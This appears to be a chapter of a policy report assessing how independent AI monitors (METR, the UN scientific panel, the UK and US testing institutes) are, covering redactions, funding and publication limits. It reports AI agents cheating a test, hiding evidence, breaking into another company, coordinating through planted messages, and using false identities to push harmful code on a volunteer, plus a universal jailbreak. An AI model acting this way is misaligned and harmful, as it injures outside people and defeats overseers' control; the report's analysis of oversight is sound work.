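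METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, though Infobae notes that METR is very uncertain about that share. If the old pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would work at a pace of 1.2 without it. The speed-up from AI is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The same share would give speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.1 for METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 for the present pace.

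The speed-up from AI can also be larger than the total acceleration. Suppose the easy discoveries have run out, so that Anthropic without AI would work at only 0.8 times its old pace. If AI doubled that pace, the total acceleration would be 1.6 times.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speed-up caused by AI as at least 1.5. This is compatible with METR's total of about 2, because Anthropic's figure covers only the AI speed-up, and a value of 1.7 for that would fit both. The gap between the two numbers therefore doesn't show that Anthropic understated its progress.

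The distinction matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold at about this level. In its August risk report, quoted by SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said that AI improving itself might start to become a concern at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". It judged, with less confidence than before, that it had not reached that point. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

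If the threshold refers to total acceleration, METR's central estimate puts Anthropic at the threshold. If only AI's contribution counts, a figure of 1.7 is below it. Cotra, who describes the Anthropic report as the work of colleagues, wrote that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted by thezvi). Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, promised that the company would publish its own assessment within weeks. Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, but it now has to explain its answer alongside an outside estimate.

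### Anthropic's redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR conceded in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

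McCandlish said the material was redacted because it is commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what drives the speed-up might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but maintained that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions".

The safety reason is plausible because, if METR is right, a detailed account of Anthropic's methods would be valuable to every other developer. But a company could give the same reason for removing almost anything informative about its pace, and readers can't tell whether a given cut protected the public or the business. It would help if somebody with no stake in Anthropic could read the full version in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it.

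Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. An outside finding that its research has doubled in speed may alarm people who worry about AI, but it could equally please investors, so this headline result is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it first appears. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, published the same day, is a better test. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

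### Does unpaid mean independent?

METR is largely financially independent of the companies. The $400,000 in credits at OpenAI was just over 0.5 per cent of the commitments METR had raised in the previous six months, and nothing in either report suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic chose METR's staff. METR's independence is weakest on access, because a nonprofit can look for another donor if it loses one, but only Anthropic can provide Anthropic's internal data. Each company also controlled which non-public evidence METR could publish about it.

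A company that dislikes a report can decline the next visit. In a footnote to the OpenAI report, METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with companies and knew a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators. It writes that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but it stands by its substantive claims.

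This admission shows that the thought of future access affected some of the investigators' decisions, but it does not show capture. Comparing the private drafts with the published text might show whether the changes softened anything important, but only METR and OpenAI have the drafts.

METR's record counts in its favour. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research. METR (2026) concluded that, on the evidence in that report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But evidence that had appeared since February, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do research in key areas. METR also told Anthropic to survey more of its staff and ask better questions.

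Both companies kept working with METR afterwards. Three months after the May review, METR began its eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, although McCandlish says the planning had started earlier in the year. OpenAI let a METR employee spend three weeks testing its system for monitoring its own agents, and METR published the results two months after its report on the break-in. This record is short, and both companies badly needed outside credibility at the time. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and Anthropic's chief executive was publicly calling for outside evaluators. A company under less pressure might be quicker to take offence and end METR's access.

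There is also some evidence that METR doesn't just find what it expects. According to thezvi, its team had not expected much acceleration before the Anthropic investigation. METR's staff do have strong opinions, and one of its investigators at OpenAI called the incident "a major warning shot" in the blog Planned Obsolescence, while making clear that this was a personal view. Readers who think METR is too worried about AI can still separate these opinions from the counts of agents and messages.

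METR is also unusually careful to disclose its terms, which vary by project. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without redactions, so it could see what Anthropic was removing. METR tries to mark each place in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* where non-public evidence affected its conclusions.

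This kind of disclosure is far better than an unmarked gap because readers learn that something is missing and how much it matters. But they still can't check the conclusion, and disclosure doesn't help when a company never invites METR. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, which could be one way around the need for management's consent. The Trust had not asked for an audit when the August report came out, according to The Next Web.

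## The UN scientific panel: findings without prescriptions

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts at the United Nations, works from evidence that others have gathered, whereas METR reads companies' internal records and publishes as much as the companies allow. The panel tells governments what the evidence shows overall, without recommending how to respond. UN News (2026) describes this role as "scientific rather than regulatory", which makes the panel a monitor.

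### What the General Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 in a resolution that, according to the UN, passed by consensus. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) give the panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it can add shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. Its remit excludes military AI.

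Members serve for three years and speak for themselves, not for their governments. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, but the nationality rule limits members from those two countries to a combined four of the 40 seats. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also led the *International AI Safety Report*.

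Secretary-General António Guterres said he picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three bodies, according to Inquirer. All three bodies belong to the UN system, so the review was not independent of the UN. The Trump administration complained that the selection was not transparent and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The complaint about selection is harder to dismiss than the one about authority, because the panel has no authority over AI, while choosing 40 people from more than 2,600 leaves a lot of room for discretion.

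### Declared interests and named donors

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so while they serve. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be made public, though it does require this for donations. It also has no rule about when a member with a conflict should stay out of a discussion.

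The panel needs donations because the General Assembly gave it no budget of its own. The Secretary-General has to find it a secretariat "within existing resources", and the resolution encourages governments, foundations and the private sector to contribute the rest. The resolution does not stop AI companies from donating, as long as the gift is public.

So far the named funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel's first report did not disclose the amounts or conditions of this funding, or any declarations of members' interests. It adds that this is not evidence of capture.

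Two months later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties would be a route to capture. The panel could make such reports much easier to assess by publishing the declarations it already has to collect.

### A formula from climate science

The phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Under the IPCC's governing principles, its reports should be neutral with respect to policy, but they can still discuss policies. For example, a report can estimate what a carbon tax would cost and how far it would cut emissions, but it can't tell a government to introduce one.

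The division of labour is meant to let governments share a set of facts even when they disagree about what to do, provided that accepting the facts doesn't commit them to somebody else's policy. United Nations University (2025) advises scientific bodies of this kind to avoid prescriptive policymaking but to keep their results directly usable in decisions.

In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed an AI body modelled on the IPCC, two years before the General Assembly acted. They thought it would have to work much faster than the IPCC and would need comparable legitimacy, which it could earn through a focus on "facts and analysis more than prescription". That wording allows some prescription, and one of the observatory's six activities would be to offer governments policy options and even model laws. A model law is closer to a recommendation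 than a list of options is, because somebody has already chosen among the options.

The observatory would also have gathered its own evidence. Mulgan and colleagues proposed a standard global database of AI incidents and a registry of the most important AI systems, and suggested that the observatory could set rules for outsiders' access to models. The UN panel was not given any of these functions.

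| | IPCC | Proposed Global AI Observatory | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments | Governments, scientific bodies, universities and others | 40 individuals |
| Evidence | Published research | Its own database and registry, plus research | Existing research |
| Government approval of the text | Line by line, for the main summary | Not specified | None in the resolution |
| Policy content | Options | Options and model laws | Options |

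The largest difference between the IPCC and the UN panel is that governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, although scientists write the full reports. In 2014 some governments objected to charts that showed emissions by countries' income group. The charts were removed from the summary but stayed in the full report.

Tucker and colleagues call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, and find it unclear whether the UN panel's reports go through anything similar. The resolution gives governments no veto over the text, but lets them question the co-chairs up to twice a year. The General Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. A government that dislikes a finding could therefore argue against keeping the panel. Governments also find it awkward to reject a summary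 they have approved, an advantage the UN panel lacks.

### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It examines the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, so its main evidence concerns systems in training and testing, not products in ordinary use. The brief appeared about ten weeks after the break-in, whereas a full IPCC assessment takes years. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" that it may still revise.

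The panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research, so its findings are subject to the limits of each source. For example, METR's investigation covered events from 26 June, but the brief goes back to May. For the earlier weeks, the panel had to rely largely on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

Much of the brief relies on the distinction between mistakes and misalignment. An AI system that makes a mistake may lack knowledge or misunderstand a request, and a more competent system will make fewer mistakes. A misaligned system takes a series of actions that work together towards a goal its user doesn't want. Better planning can make misalignment worse because the system gets better at reaching that goal. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel classifies the OpenAI incident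 as misalignment because the agents worked together to cheat on a test and hide the evidence.

How far such a failure goes depends on the agents' goals, capabilities and environment, which includes the tools and networks they can reach. El Cronista's *IA fuera de control* explains that each offers a way to limit the damage, but that security controls may restrict what an agent does without removing the goal behind it. The panel's most quoted conclusion is therefore that OpenAI's success in stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

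The evidence supports this modest claim well. Stopping one threat doesn't show that a safeguard would stop a more capable one. The panel notes that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others consider it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It doesn't say that people will lose control of AI, or estimate how likely that is or when it might happen.

The brief lists options from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity rather than making recommendations. One is to design systems on the assumption that any single safeguard may fail. Another is "defence in depth", the use of several independent layers of protection so that one failure doesn't spread. A third combines human authority to intervene with automatic protections, since agents may act too quickly for a person to respond. The panel also discusses legal liability and insurance.

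### One finding in four forms

The General Assembly didn't define "non-prescriptive", so whether this list stays within the mandate depends on how the term is interpreted. A hypothetical case helps clarify it. A laboratory tests an AI agent behind network restrictions, and the agent sometimes gets past them. A panel could report this in four ways.

| Form | Text | Within the mandate? |
|---|---|---|
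| Measurement | "The agent got past its restrictions in 14 of 2,000 test runs." | Yes, if the panel is reporting existing research |
| Risk estimate | "In 10,000 similar tasks the agent would escape about 70 times, and very likely between 40 and 120 times. There is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one escape would damage another organisation's systems (low confidence)." | Yes |
| Judgement of acceptability | "This risk is unacceptable." | No, on the best reading |
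| Recommendation | "Governments should ban the agent from the internet until it escapes less than once in 10,000 tasks." | No |

The risk estimate goes beyond the measurement because it depends on the assumption that future tasks will resemble the test and on expert judgement about the chance of damage. But the panel's mandate under the resolution includes assessing risks, so the panel must be allowed to make such estimates.

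The judgement of acceptability is hard to classify. It isn't strictly a prescription, because it doesn't tell anyone what to do. But whether 70 escapes are too many depends on what the agent is good for, who benefits and who is harmed, and no experiment can settle how to weigh these. In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". A judgement about what people should tolerate doesn't fit that description. The panel could still report that the agent exceeds a limit a government has already set, because the government made the value judgement when it set the limit.

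By this test, the list of options is within the mandate, because reporting that aviation uses layered safeguards, and what they achieve, is description. Some news outlets still presented the options as demands. El Cronista's headline describes them as safeguards that the UN is asking for, and dpa-AFX's headline, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, is similar.

The panel contributed to this confusion. Common Dreams quotes the brief's statement that the incident "illustrates why several layers of safeguards need to be combined". Without a stated aim, "need" is a recommendation. The official press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), goes further, quoting panel member Qinghua Lu as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Members can have personal opinions, but readers will take a quotation in an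 official release as the panel's position. The release also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which sounds like a finding but gives readers nothing to measure. These are small lapses that editing could easily have fixed.

The recommendations came from outside the panel. On the day the panel released the brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, and Guterres noted its call to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adopts the panel's conclusion about more capable systems and argues for a supervisor with the authority to stop an AI project. A reader could accept that conclusion without accepting either idea.

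A list of options can also steer readers by what it emphasises. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the brief treats a company's failure as a technical puzzle about its models. They contend that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the panel concentrates on technical controls when existing principles of corporate liability already give enough reason to act. They also object to language that suggests agents have motives, such as the statement that some "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the sake of the group.

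The criticism of the panel's emphasis is reasonable, since the panel could have given legal remedies as much space as technical ones. The charge that it excuses OpenAI is weaker, because Tucker and colleagues themselves quote a passage where the panel attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The panel could not have adopted their preferred answer, holding the company liable, because that is a recommendation.

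### How much evidence is enough?

A deeper objection is that even a plain finding depends on values. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people would want much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

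Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a panel has to either announce a danger or stay silent, and the evidence gives a probability *p* that the danger is real. Missing a real danger would cost *M*, and a false alarm would cost *F*. The expected cost of silence is *pM*, and the expected cost of an announcement is (1 − *p*)*F*. Announcing is therefore better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

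*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should announce the danger at any probability above 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad, it is 90 per cent. Two panels could agree that the probability is 30 per cent and still publish opposite findings because they disagree about how bad each mistake is. Studying the agents more closely might change the probability, but it wouldn't settle how to compare a stolen password with a delayed medical discovery.

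Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave decision-makers to judge how serious each possible error would be. The IPCC does something like this with a fixed vocabulary. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. A separate scale shows the authors' confidence in the underlying evidence.

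Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 30 per cent has accepted the claim that it is 30 per cent, and had to decide when the evidence for that was good enough. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements also enter much earlier, when researchers decide what to count. In one of her examples, different groups of pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Somebody had to decide how to classify the borderline cases, and counting them as tumours out of caution would make the chemical look more dangerous.

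The Loss of Control Observatory had to make the same kind of decision. Its threshold of 5 gave 698 incidents, and a threshold of 6 would have given 182. Neither number is wrong, but raising the threshold excludes real cases along with false reports.

So Rudner was right that scientists can't remove values from their findings entirely, but that doesn't make every finding a recommendation. Because the Observatory published its scores, a reader who prefers the stricter threshold can use the figure of 182 instead, which would be impossible if it had said only that incidents are "common". Stating probabilities and publishing counting rules doesn't remove every value judgement, but it makes the remaining ones small enough for a reader to find and change.

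The panel's refusal to give a probability for severe loss of control is harder to judge. Tucker and colleagues describe it as a "presumed neutral position", and it does require the panel to decide how reliable an estimate must be to be worth publishing. An invented number would be worse than none, but the panel could ask its 40 members for their own estimates and publish the range, labelled as opinion. Governments would learn more about the disagreement from a range of, say, 0.1 to 20 per cent than from a statement that experts disagree.

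### Conditions and dissent

Scientists can also keep value judgements out of a conclusion by putting it in the form "if the aim is X, then Y". In 2018 the IPCC reported that, in scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. This finding doesn't instruct governments to cut emissions, because they can reject the 1.5°C aim or decide that it costs too much.

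The panel could also state an aim in a finding about the invented agent. "If the aim is fewer than one escape in 10,000 tasks, these restrictions are not enough" is well within the mandate, because the tests suggest about 70 escapes in 10,000. Adding an aim would also fix the panel's sentence about layered safeguards, which could have said that a company needs several layers if it wants to stop one failure from spreading.

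Conditional statements can still favour a policy, because somebody chooses the conditions. A panel that only asked what strict safety would require could push governments towards it without recommending it. To avoid this, the panel would also need to examine competing aims, for example by asking how the same restrictions would burden a small firm or a hospital that wants to use agents.

Published dissent helps when members disagree about the evidence itself. The panel says its mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but in its July report it noted only that "no member endorses every point", which Tucker and colleagues criticise for smoothing over the differences. Readers can't tell from that phrase whether one member objected to a footnote or fifteen objected to the main conclusion. Courts publish dissenting opinions with reasons, and the panel could similarly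 state, for example, that 31 members found the evidence sufficient and nine did not.

Companies would probably quote the nine dissenting members whenever a finding was inconvenient. But if members have to agree on every sentence, they may bargain until the wording is vague enough for everyone to accept, which hides both the majority's view and the minority's.

The panel chooses a subject before it reports confidence levels, conditions or dissent, and that choice also involves values. The resolution lets the panel choose the topics of its thematic briefs. Tucker and colleagues ask why it began with agents escaping a test rather than another kind of harm. A good answer is that the incident was recent, serious and unusually well documented. But that documentation depended on OpenAI giving METR access, and a panel that favours well-documented cases will tend to study the companies that open their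 records. The panel could reduce that bias by publishing the topics it considered for each brief and its reasons for rejecting the others.

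## The UK and US government institutes: testing without regulatory power

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government offices that test frontier models, often before the public can use them. Unlike the UN panel, which has to rely on other people's evidence, they can produce their own. But they have only a monitor's powers and can't make a company hand over a model, change it or hold it back.

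### Two offices with no law of their own

Both institutes began in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. The British one is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US one, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. No act of Parliament or Congress created either institute, so each government can rename, redirect or close its own by administrative decision.

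CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. The UK institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, while the story calls CAISI "tiny".

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements with the companies. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists CAISI's partners as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK institute has similar arrangements, and for its tests it can switch off some of the filters that normally block dangerous requests. No law requires either institute to publish its results, or protects it if a minister tells it not to.

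| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Administrative decision | Administrative decision |
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Far fewer |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, with five companies |
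| Results in 2026 | Published some, including its own failures | Stopped publishing model assessments in June |

The lack of power matters most when a test goes badly. In April 2026 the UK institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards on a range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, then released the model even though the institute had been unable to verify the final version (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). The fix may well have worked, but a regulator with power over releases could have required OpenAI to wait for outside confirmation.

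### Ten runs out of 122

The UK institute's most striking result of 2026 came from a test that went wrong. In July, its staff were comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent has to solve a security problem. They ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' filters against hacking, so the evidence comes from testing versions of the models that customers can't buy.

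On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all the records. In 10 of the 122 runs they found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

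Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, which both happened in one run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3 per cent. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts in public for other agents working on the same problem, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single sustained effort. The test shows that these models can behave like this, which is important, but the percentages are poor estimates of how often they would.

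The institute accepted much of the blame. Some of the instructions were wrong and led the agent to believe that it could only succeed by going beyond the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had no system for watching the runs live, and it couldn't tell when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

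This is fairly good evidence that a government tester can publish things that embarrass it and the companies it depends on. The evidence would be stronger if the institute could realistically have stayed silent. But others could easily have told the story first, because the volunteer had already seen the harmful code and the institute had to contact GitHub, which hosted it, to clean up.

The institute wants METR to review the incident, and the two were still working out the scope when the report came out. METR is already one of the institute's partners, so some readers will want a reviewer with fewer ties, but the scope matters more. OpenAI excluded its own safeguards from METR's investigation there, and a review that excluded the institute's safeguards would miss the main question.

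### What CAISI found about monitoring released systems

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from CAISI, examines why AI systems are hard to monitor after release. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, and contains no tests of any model. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in the workshops. Two reviewers sorted what people had said into six kinds of monitoring, which cover whether a system still works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society.

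The most basic problem was a lack of agreed methods. Participants weren't sure what to measure, which tools to trust or what to do when they noticed something odd. Each AI incident database uses its own criteria, so their totals are hard to compare or combine. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends too heavily on news coverage, a criticism that fits the OECD's monitor.

Access was the other recurring difficulty. Even firms that hold evidence about use may be unable to share it because they promised their customers privacy. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams had to work out a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team that couldn't see them failed. This is a reason to worry about investigations such as METR's at OpenAI, whose agreed scope excluded the training data.

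Workshop participants talked more about how people use and misunderstand AI systems, while the papers dealt more with security. The report suggests that researchers may have neglected these human factors. That is plausible, but the comparison counts what participants happened to bring up, and it relies on notes of their remarks.

CAISI's findings are non-prescriptive. The report records repeated calls for guidance without telling Congress or the companies to do anything. Critics of the government could still use it. When the White House announced plans in May to test models before release, Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* quoted CAISI's own words on the importance of monitoring after release, and objected that early accounts of the plans left out the auditing and impact assessments that experts had long called for. (Data & Society is a research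 institute in New York.)

### New names and new priorities

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. So the department that tests Anthropic's models also wants the company's help, which could make a harsh finding awkward for the department.

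The US went further in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre, CAISI, would replace the AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) said that CAISI would serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, reflecting President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

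The agency adopted some of its government's vocabulary in the monitoring report. The category for effects on society covers whether a system promotes "human flourishing", and a footnote cites the same phrase in the White House's AI Action Plan. This is a small example, and it doesn't appear to have changed any findings.

Someone has to decide whether public money should go into testing for hacking or for racial bias, and elected governments are entitled to make that choice. Voters can remove ministers who choose badly. But once a subject is dropped, there may be nobody in government examining it. That leaves the evidence incomplete, though it does not make the existing evidence false.

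### CAISI loses its directors and its reports

In April 2026 CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed Burns, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. According to another account, the Commerce Department changed its mind while Burns was still joining. Conflict of interest could have been a legitimate reason to hesitate, since Burns would have overseen tests of a former employer and its rivals. But a rule on such conflicts could have dealt with that before the appointment.

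The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, according to MeriTalk. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Quartz (2026) reports that nobody gave a reason and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. Raman still held the post in November.

Meanwhile, CAISI's place in the White House's plans was uncertain. In early May the New York Times reported that the administration might set up a group of officials and company executives to design a pre-release review of new models. One option would have put the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge. Even then, a bad result would not necessarily have stopped a release. Hatheway notes that industry sources told the newspaper CAISI had been "sidelined".

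The evidence for that was mixed at first. The day after the Times report, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which suggests it still had work to do. But later that month, as Transformer reports, the Commerce Department removed the details of those agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

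The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributes the halt in publication to officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The halt was to last until the government implemented a new executive order that moved model testing towards a classified process. Companies would still submit their models, but the public would see few of the results. The government finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret.

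Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish again (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, press release, 2026). Budd (2026) sent the Commerce Secretary only a copy, which suggests the senator thought the decision lay with Cairncross and Kratsios. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

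In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. The group will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). A week later, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who did not want to be named.

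Reporting to the White House becomes a problem if the officials who decide on restrictions also control the tests, and both are secret. Nobody outside can then check whether a restriction was based on a test result or on dislike of the company. In August a group of senators complained to the White House about "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American AI models, in a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026). The reporting line isn't improper in itself, since the UK institute also answers to a minister. Some of the people the Associated Press spoke to thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

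### Has anyone interfered with a finding?

Setting an institute's priorities means deciding what it will examine, normally before it has results, for example by telling it to test for cyberattacks and ignore bias. Interfering with a finding means changing, delaying or withholding a result because of its content, for example by ordering the institute to cut a paragraph describing a favoured company's model as dangerous.

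Nothing on the public record shows that a politician altered a finding at either institute. The removal of Burns, the new names and the change in reporting lines affect who does the work and what they study, and they make interference easier. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could change or tone down CAISI's findings.

The halt in June comes closest. It went beyond a choice about what to study because it kept results from the public, and it shows that CAISI doesn't control its own publications. CAISI is therefore not independent by this report's definition. But the halt seems to have applied to model assessments in general, and nobody has shown that a particular result prompted it. A general ban also makes the worse kind of interference, suppressing a particular finding, very hard to detect, because outsiders can't tell a suppressed finding from a routine one if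 CAISI publishes neither.

Khanna's complaint could turn out to be a clearer case. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes information on content manipulation as missing from CAISI's latest work, which suggests that CAISI still published some work. The omission reflects a change in government priorities if CAISI no longer runs those tests, but it is interference if CAISI ran them and somebody removed the results. The Commerce Department could settle the matter by saying which tests CAISI ran.

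The UK record is cleaner, and the July report was uncomfortable for everyone involved. But readers can't see whether ministers or companies softened drafts, so the absence of scandals is only moderate evidence of independence.

### Public money and borrowed models

Taxes fund both institutes, so an AI company that dislikes a test can't respond by cutting off their funding. The UK institute also has enough money to support other monitors, including the Loss of Control Observatory, while METR has to raise its budget from donors.

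A company can respond to an institute's tests by withholding its next model. The institutes share this weakness with METR, and public funding does not remove it. They may be better placed than METR, though, because a large company has reasons to stay on good terms with a government that buys its products and could one day regulate it. This pressure is strongest on companies that want something from the government concerned, and it weakens if the government shows little interest in the tests.

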